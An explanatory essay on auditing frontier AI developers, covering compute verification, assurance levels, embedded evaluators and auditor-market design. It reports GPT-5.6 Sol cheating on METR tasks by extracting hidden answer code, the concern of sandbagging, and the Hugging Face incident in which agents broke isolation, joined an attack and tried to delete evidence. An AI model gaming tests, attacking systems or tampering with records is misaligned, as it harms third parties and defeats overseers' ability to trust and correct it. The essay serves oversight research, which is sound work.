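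Sampled recomputation tests the logs more directly. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. An auditor can choose a random stretch between two checkpoints, rerun it with the recorded data and code, and check whether the result is close enough to the later checkpoint. The rerun also shows how many operations that stretch required. If a developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The auditor does not need to repeat the whole run, which would take as much compute as training the model.

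A developer can try to defeat such a test by inventing data and code that reproduce the expected result. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need reliable ways to detect this. Sampling also cannot reveal training that the developer never recorded. To detect that, the verifier needs an independent record of what the chips were doing.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to make that record. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Devices in the data centre would copy the traffic between machines and compute a short digital fingerprint of it, called a hash. The verifier would receive only the hashes. Later it could choose some of them at random and require the developer to enter the original data into an isolated facility, which would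 rerun the work and release only an agreed result. If the developer had changed the data in the meantime, it would no longer match the hash.

A mismatch could result from cheating, a software bug or a random hardware fault. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy an agreement. Excusing every mismatch as a fault would be equally damaging, since it would give cheats a ready explanation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice. The same procedure would be useful in a domestic audit, where an unexplained difference between two totals could also come from either.

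### What verifiers can use now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The others are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect that developers or states could get around the technical layers until researchers and manufacturers make substantial progress.

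Harack and colleagues also judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but think they could after about five years of serious effort. Cankaya aims to deploy a system in weeks or months by adding monitoring devices to existing data centres. The devices are meant to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware they monitor. In principle, engineers could build the system from parts already on sale. But it is still only a design, and Cankaya says it needs more criticism before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

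All three works consider agreements between states and assume that a rival government might use its full resources to hide a violation. A domestic authority checking a company has an easier task. It can have legal powers to demand documents, enter a data centre, question employees and punish false answers. Bills, logs, interviews and sampled recomputation may therefore be enough to enforce a national compute threshold, even though they would not satisfy two rival states that had agreed to slow down.

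The evidence needed also depends on the rule's purpose. Cankaya argues that a model's total training compute is too coarse a measure to expose secret AI development, and wants evidence about each workload the chips run. That detail is necessary for an agreement that bans certain uses of AI, but most of it would be unnecessary for a notification duty, where the dispute is about the total.

### One ledger or shared data

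Undeclared computing gives supporters of a central verifier a strong argument. An auditor who works for one developer sees mainly the sites and contracts that the developer discloses. A single body with legal access to the records of every chip seller, cloud provider and developer could check them against each other for discrepancies.

In the example, 50,000 chips running for 90 days provide 108 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer declares all of these and a total of 0.97 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its subsidiary has also rented 24 million chip-hours from a second cloud provider to generate private training data for the same model. At 25% utilisation, those hours add 0.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP and bring the total to 1.19 × 10²⁶. The developer's auditor might never learn of the second contract. A central verifier would see that the cloud provider had billed for hours that no developer had declared.

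The ledger would also help find chips that a company had bought but not placed at any declared site, and hours that two customers had both claimed. These would be leads to follow, but many would have innocent explanations. A company may store chips, resell some or close its accounts on a different date from its supplier.

Matching records can check only the quantities that sellers and cloud providers record. A complete ledger could establish the 108 million chip-hours, and therefore a maximum of 3.89 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether the chips ran at 25% or 40% utilisation, or whether an experiment belonged in the total. Outsiders also have fewer invoices to compare for a company such as Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. Sales and data centres abroad would be missing unless other countries shared their figures. No body is known to have matched records in this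 way for AI compute, so it is uncertain how many hidden runs the method would find.

Any licensed auditor could make the same comparison if it had the same data. That would require sellers and cloud providers to report to a common register, even though they are not the auditors' clients. The register would need one unit of measurement, one reporting period and a reliable way to connect subsidiaries with their parent companies. Auditors could then catch one another's errors more easily. A shared register would be as attractive to spies as a central ledger, and more people would have access to it.

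The harder problem is deciding who should investigate entries that do not match. Suppose that two companies train a model in succession and each declares 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each company's auditor may correctly confirm its own client's figure, even though the model has received 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The shared data might be enough to connect the two runs, but neither auditor would have a contract to investigate the other's client. Someone needs the duty and the legal power to pursue such a case. The register's operator could take this on without auditing any developer itself.

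There is therefore a strong case for centralising the reporting rules, the register and the investigation of unmatched entries. The case is weaker for examining each developer's logs, which separate auditors could do just as well under a common counting standard. The EU has centralised a different part of the task by requiring every provider above the threshold to notify the Commission. The information requests that Mondaq describes go to model providers, so the AI Office would also need regular figures from the companies that sell or rent out the chips to build a matching ledger.

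## Checking a safety declaration

Suppose a developer declares three things about a new model: it failed a set of cyberattack tests, a filter blocks dangerous requests, and the remaining risk is very low. An auditor would need different evidence for each claim. The auditor can use records to confirm what happened in the tests. The filter may later be turned off, so the auditor has to examine it in use. Whether the remaining risk is low enough depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept.

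### What an auditor needs to see

To confirm a test result, an auditor needs the questions, the exact version of the model, transcripts of its attempts and the rule for scoring them. The auditor also needs the settings, such as which tools the model could use and how long it could work. With these, the auditor can rerun part of the test and conclude that this version got this score under these conditions.

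A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check that a test measures what it is meant to measure, and that the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. They also want developers to promise not to train on the auditors' questions. Auditors could plant recognisable data among the questions to find out later whether a developer had broken this promise.

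To confirm that a safeguard is in operation, an auditor has to examine the systems people actually use. A filter may work in a demonstration but be turned off for some customers or for the company's own staff. The auditor needs the settings of each version in use, the safeguard's logs, and permission to attack it. They can then tell whether the safeguard was running on a certain date and withstood the attacks they tried, though someone else may find an attack that works.

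In the summer of 2026, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes, so the public has only the company's word for them.

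A claim that the remaining risk is acceptable usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. The auditor needs the whole argument, any evidence against it, and access to the people who decided it was good enough. METR (2026) reviewed one such argument, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, about the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automated research and development. METR updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another update if the public version differed in ways that materially affected its opinion.

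Reviewers can find a false premise or a gap in the reasoning. They can also estimate the probability of a disaster, although with little past experience to draw on. But they cannot determine from the evidence how low that probability has to be.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Each of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels requires more time and access than the one below it.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What the auditor assumes |
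|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says is true |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; compute records; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
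| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; hardware tests; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

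An audit at level 1 or 2 can catch mistakes and negligence, but it is less likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive the auditor. After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they might add that they had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need level 4.

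Even when a company is honest, an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company as a whole. For instance, the company may guard its public chatbot carefully but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them and run the model without filters. The higher levels reduce this risk because the auditor sees more of the company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Level 3 depends on finding undisclosed training runs, the same problem that makes compute declarations hard to check. Level 4 also requires records that reveal tampering, tests of the chips themselves and audit teams that work independently of each other. Researchers have tried secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's test, but only on small systems outside normal production.

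With enough investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, though Brundage and colleagues consider both dates uncertain. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

### When a finding expires

A safety finding needs expiry conditions because developers keep changing the systems that auditors have examined. OpenAI, for example, was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood reviewed it. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings did not cover what OpenAI added during the visit.

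Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed it again. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, and would do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes daily.

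Experts do not yet agree on which changes are material enough to cancel a certificate. A certificate would rarely be valid if every software update cancelled it, but a developer allowed to decide which updates matter could keep relying on an outdated one. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to set the expiry rule before the audit starts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can notice such changes sooner. Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the access an Anthropic employee has, and in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. The two companies have since set up different arrangements.

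According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company with which it also has other business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

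If the last exclusion covers the number of parameters, METR could not use the formula 6 × P × D to recalculate a model's training compute and would have to rely on hardware records.

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic could have blocked a result if they know only that an "independent evaluator" examined the claim.

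OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
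- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

An OpenAI employee would normally have wider access than this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information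 from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. But Anthropic agreed to broader access a month earlier, despite the same lack of standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House Accord, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September pledge.

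OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term is particularly useful because, if Apollo reports no sign of sabotage, readers can check whether its evaluators had access to the places where they would have expected to find it.

Both companies let some evaluators work for months and see internal evidence, as a level 2 audit requires. Neither company's arrangements reach level 3, because the evaluators cannot examine every system and decision.

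### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Better access does not settle how to score a test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

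P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

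| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

If β is 1 for all three estimates, the model would complete a 24-hour task about 32% of the time with a horizon of 11.3 hours, 75% with 71 hours and 92% with 270 hours.

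The estimates vary so much partly because the test contains few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so changing the results of a few long tasks can move the whole curve. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, several of the most informative tasks had no data left.

An evaluator can reasonably count a model's cheating as failure, count it as success, or discard the attempts. If the aim is to find out what work the model can do within the rules, cheating should count as failure. But this can understate the model's ability, since it may cheat on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success makes more sense if the worry is that a model will reach its goal by any means, because finding a hidden flaw also takes skill. The resulting score is a weaker measure of ordinary software work. Discarding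 the attempts avoids both assumptions but may remove the tasks that would distinguish a strong model from a weaker one.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. If nobody had fixed the rule in advance, the developer could argue for 11.3 hours and a critic for 270. Both could cite the same transcripts, and an auditor could not settle the dispute by rerunning the test.

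Scientists deal with a similar temptation by preregistering their studies, recording their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits. For a time horizon, the rule would have to define cheating and specify how auditors should look for it and how to score it. It would also need a minimum number of long tasks and a way to handle uncertainty. Even under METR's standard rule, the interval from 5 to 40 hours includes the hypothetical 24-hour threshold, so lawmakers would need a rule for such cases, as they would for compute estimates.

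A fixed rule would make the score consistent, but a weak test would still be unreliable. METR followed its standard rule and still did not consider 11.3 hours a robust measurement. A regulator could use such a number to decide whether a duty applied, as long as nobody mistook it for an accurate measure of what the model could do.

The rule also has to cover the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, lets it use tools and returns the results. METR's harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and action. For this evaluation, OpenAI also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the harness for Codex, its coding agent. A harness designed for a particular model may help it perform better, and METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Using the same harness for every model makes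 developers easier to compare, while each developer's own harness may give a better idea of the most its model can do. An auditor could run both, but the standard should specify in advance which score counts.

METR still reached an overall conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to form an expert opinion, but another expert could weigh the same evidence differently.

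OpenAI also had to approve METR's public account. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What the Hugging Face investigation established

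In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a six-day examination of the incident for METR at OpenAI's premises. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

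The investigators also checked how complete their evidence was by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the agents' actions that had produced them. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. An auditor of any safety declaration could use the same method, sampling one set of records to find gaps in another.

This evidence depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and the investigators began with about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set after they pointed out gaps, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had made only the original visit, they would have known much less about what they were missing.

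OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They did not verify OpenAI's separate report. Their work could support a ruling that the agents' isolation had failed, but not that OpenAI had repaired it.

The investigators also could not rule out altered records. Some agents had tried to change or delete evidence. The investigators saw no successful deletion, but OpenAI collected the message archive only after agents had gained wide control over the system that held it. The developer is the main party with a reason to falsify logs in a compute audit, but when an audit covers AI agents, the agents may have both a reason and the means to do so.

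There was also too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it. Using another company's model might have reduced the conflict of interest, but that model could still have made mistakes.

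The investigators concluded that the models seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. To find out why the models became willing to do this, researchers would need more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In a more thorough investigation, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed.

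### Facts and judgements

A single body could rule consistently on whether a developer ran a test as described, which model version it used, and what the model scored under a fixed scoring rule. It could also determine whether a safeguard was running on a given date and whether the company followed its own release procedure. Different auditors could reach the same findings if they had the same standard and access. A single body would matter most when the standard was incomplete, because it could settle an ambiguity once and apply the answer to every developer.

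The strength of a safeguard is harder to rule on. The body could check whether a safeguard withstood a fixed set of attacks, which would allow fair comparisons between companies. But developers would learn to defend against that set, so some of the testing would have to be open-ended, and the results of that open-ended testing would depend on the testers' skill.

Experts have to judge whether a test would have revealed a dangerous ability and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A single body could still make their opinions easier to compare by asking every developer for the same evidence. METR attempted something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

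The evidence can also be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice more serious problems too. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Even if a verifier accurately certified that the rate of cheating had fallen, experts could still disagree about whether the new model was safer.

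## One auditor or several

A second auditor may catch a false declaration that the first one missed, but it may also give the developer a second chance to get one approved. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how the rules combine the auditors' findings and whether the developer can choose its auditors.

### What three auditors add

Suppose an auditor approves 20% of false declarations and rejects 5% of true ones. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has reliable error rates for audits of frontier developers. If three such auditors examine each declaration, make their mistakes independently, and can each block approval, 0.8% of false declarations (0.2³) get through. The same rule blocks 14.3% of true declarations (1 − 0.95³), because all three auditors have to approve them.

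A majority vote gives different results, and so does a rule that lets the developer try one auditor after another until one approves.

| Rule | False declaration passes | True declaration blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 20% | 5% |
| Three auditors, any objection blocks | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three auditors, the majority decides | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three auditors, one approval is enough | 48.8% | About 0.01% |

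The auditors are equally skilled in every row. Changing the rule moves the share of false declarations that pass from under 1% to almost half, while changing the number of auditors has a smaller effect. With five auditors instead of three, a majority vote would let through 5.8% instead of 10.4%. If one approval were enough, five auditors would do worse than three, letting through 67.2%. A law that required more auditors but let the developer choose among their reports could therefore let more false declarations pass.

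Whether any single objection or only a majority vote should block a declaration depends on which error does more damage. If 10 of every 100 declarations are false, blocking on any objection lets through about 0.1 of them and wrongly blocks about 13 true ones. A majority vote lets through about one false declaration and wrongly blocks fewer than one true one. Blocking on any objection is therefore better only if approving a false declaration does at least about 13 times as much damage as blocking a true one. That seems unlikely for an ordinary procurement certificate and quite possible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Under a mutual promise to slow down, where both errors do serious damage, the parties might prefer to let one objection open an investigation without treating it as proof of a violation.

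### Shared mistakes

The calculation assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. People who can evaluate frontier models have often worked at the same few organisations, and they use many of the same tests. They also depend on records the developer supplies. If a company has deleted a training run from its logs, three auditors who read the logs will all miss it.

In a simple model of this problem, the auditors all reach the same result in a share r of cases, because they rely on the same evidence or method. In the remaining cases their errors are independent. If any objection blocks approval, then

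P(false declaration passes) = r × 0.2 + (1 − r) × 0.2³

The other rules change in the same way.

| Share of cases with a common result | False passes: any objection blocks | False passes: majority decides | False passes: one approval is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 34.4% |
| 80% | 16.2% | 18.1% | 25.8% |

If their errors are independent, three auditors under the strictest rule let through one twenty-fifth as many false declarations as one auditor. If half of the cases have a common result, they let through about half as many. If 80% do, the share of false declarations let through falls only from 20% to 16.2%, which would hardly justify paying for two more audits, especially as the rule would still block 6.9% of true declarations. Shared mistakes also make auditor shopping less effective, because a developer that fails with one auditor is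 more likely to fail with the next.

Additional auditors help most when they examine different evidence. For a compute declaration, one could work from the cloud provider's bills, another from the training logs and a third from interviews with staff. A developer making a false declaration would then have to mislead all three in different ways.

Auditors who use AI to read large volumes of records could easily share blind spots. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists known biases of language models that judge other models' work: they favour longer answers, react to the order in which they see the answers, and rate output from their own model family too highly. If three auditing firms all used the same model to search transcripts, they might provide little more independent scrutiny than one firm would.

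A single auditor makes rulings consistent. Suppose that two developers submit equally false declarations to separate auditors, each of whom has an independent 20% chance of missing the problem. In 32% of cases, one developer will pass and the other will fail. A central verifier that applied one method to both would treat them alike, but if it missed the problem, both would pass. It can reduce the risk of such shared errors by judging all developers against one standard while using several kinds of evidence to establish the facts.

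### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of competing private verifiers are less concerned with error rates than with who will invent better tests. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, while standards written by industry lack democratic legitimacy. They propose that elected governments set the outcomes and private regulators find ways to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be regulated under this system.

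For example, a government concerned about biological weapons could set a date by which each frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would award licences based on whether a company's methods justify high confidence that a model would not help non-state actors produce dangerous toxins. The experts would keep reviewing the licensed companies and make the standard more specific as they learn. The red-teaming companies would have a commercial reason to invest in new methods, and investors could back several approaches at once.

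In this design the verifiers compete on cost and efficiency, and the licence is supposed to stop them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark say this works only if governments check the results and are willing to revoke licences. Checking results is easier where harm is frequent enough to count. If self-driving cars overseen by one verifier crash more often than those overseen by another, the government will find out. AI catastrophes are too rare to compare verifiers this way, and waiting for them to happen would be unacceptable. For the gravest risks, the licensing experts would have to judge the quality of the verifiers' tests, so the government would still need much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

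The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark expect oversight to become simpler because a government would supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With only a handful of companies at the frontier, there might be as many regulators as developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with two or three developers could hardly support real competition among regulators. They also want switching to be easy so that regulators have to keep improving, but easy switching would also let a developer shop for a lenient regulator.

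In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) adds a political argument against a single government regulator. He argues that it could be captured by groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, and not only by the companies it regulates, which are the usual concern. A central regulator would give all these groups one place to lobby for rules that protected their work. Ball also doubts that a government agency would adopt new technology quickly or receive enough money. He cites the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which remained underfunded and used outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support for its mission.

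Under Ball's plan, developers could volunteer for certification by one of several licensed private bodies, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their users' misuse of their models. If the government revoked a negligent body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose that protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this to prevent a race to the bottom by giving developers a reason to avoid bodies with a lax reputation.

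Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a government might be reluctant to use it because revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits on the same day. The threat also works best after a serious failure has come to light, because until then outsiders may struggle to tell a lenient verifier from an efficient one. Ball also proposes annual audits, but a safety finding about a frontier model can go out of date within weeks.

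Fathom, the non-profit that has promoted IVOs in several legislatures and where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, has since taken a more cautious position. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the choice between a single IVO and a competitive market as an open question. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It thinks a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part. This is a considerable concession, because catastrophic risks are the main reason for auditing frontier developers.

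Competition among verifiers is also attractive to companies that work in many countries. In another example from Hadfield and Clark, seven private regulators offer different ways to test facial recognition systems for bias, and each country licenses the ones it trusts. A company can pick one that several countries accept, so the governments don't have to negotiate a common rule. This could help with product certificates, but it would be much less useful for an agreement between countries to limit training, because each side needs to know that the other's developers face an equally strict check.

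### What happened with credit ratings

The best-known warning about competing verifiers comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had bundled loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in tranches, or layers with different levels of risk. They paid rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade each tranche. The agencies gave AAA, the highest grade, to trillions of dollars' worth of tranches, many of which later collapsed.

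Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects AI verifiers to repeat this failure. A bank that disliked one rating agency's answer could go to another. An agency that refused to change its answer lost business at once, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating came years later and was never large enough to threaten the agency. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product, since other people would bear much of the damage from a serious failure.

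Economists distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In rating shopping, the agencies are honest but the issuer publishes only the best of several opinions, as in the last row of the first table. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modeled the ratings market to study how this can inflate ratings. In rating catering, the agencies relax their standards to keep the issuer's business.

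*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested both explanations on 2,790 CDOs. AAA tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated defaulted more often than those that only one of them had rated. If shopping were the only explanation, securities with two ratings should have been safer, because two honest agencies had approved them. Investors had expected them to be safer and accepted lower yields on them.

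The agencies' agreement was also suspicious. When both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, their grades matched for 96.3% of the capital. Yet for 716 deals with detailed records, their estimates of the probability of default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of the correlation between defaults differed by 57.2%. When Moody's model supported an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P allowed one about 7% larger than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's allowed one about 3.5% larger than its model supported.

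Larger departures from an agency's model predicted later downgrades. If the agency had departed from its model for good reasons, such as information the model left out, the adjusted deals should have held up well. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies were catering to their clients, though they caution that their regressions only approximate how the agencies reacted to each other, and that catering depends on the client's ability to shop around.

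This result is more worrying for AI audits than simple shopping. The securities had two approvals, which should have been close to the strictest rule in the calculation, but the second approval added little because each agency knew the bank could replace it. Requiring two auditors would be similarly weak if the developer could dismiss either of them.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) covered a wider range of securities and reached a partly different result. It found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had shopped for the best grade. The two studies also measured failure differently, so their findings may both be correct. But more than 80% of the tranches in the wider sample had two or three ratings, and Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping explains most of the collapse. They put much of the blame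 on statistical models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a recession. Banks built many similar securities around these models, which multiplied any error, and adding raters that used the same flawed model would not have helped.

How well the comparison with rating agencies fits AI depends partly on what one thinks the agencies lacked. Scholl stresses that the US government had certified them, much as it would license IVOs. Hadfield and Clark argue, in effect, that the problem was certification without supervision, because the agencies had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Both accounts raise the question of whether a licensing authority would punish a verifier that approved a model it should have rejected. The record in accounting is discouraging. Scholl notes that FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000,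 and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. A licensing authority would face the same dilemma if there were only three or four qualified AI verifiers.

An AI verifier might also depend more on its clients than Moody's did. If it has three frontier developers as clients, losing one costs it about a third of its income.

Competition does not always lower quality, though. Griffin and colleagues review earlier studies of corporate bonds, one of which found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse when Fitch, which issuers also pay, became a stronger competitor. Another found that S&P's ratings improved under competition from Egan-Jones, which investors pay. The effect seems to depend on whose approval the raters are competing for. Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also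 remove the incentive to innovate, which is the basis of the case for a market. That may be too pessimistic, since verifiers could still compete for licences, research grants or a larger share of the assignments if somebody could measure their accuracy.

### Dividing regulators to prevent collusion

A developer might also corrupt an auditor directly, with money, a promise of future work or a long friendly relationship. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) offers a theoretical reason to divide the work in that case. In this model, regulators may pursue their own interests and make private deals with the company they oversee. Splitting the regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators leaves each with less discretion to abuse, and commits the government in advance to a structure that is harder to capture.

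An official who saw both an AI developer's compute records and its safety tests could offer to overlook every problem in exchange for a bribe. If separate bodies examined them, the developer would have to bribe both to hide everything, and each body might expose facts that the other had agreed to ignore.

Laffont and Martimort's result assumes that regulators make only "safe" collusive offers, which the company would accept whatever its private circumstances. Real bribes and favours may not follow that pattern. In their model, the government also assigns the regulators separate tasks, whereas in a market for verifiers the company would choose between them. The model therefore supports dividing the work, but it does not support letting a developer pick its auditor.

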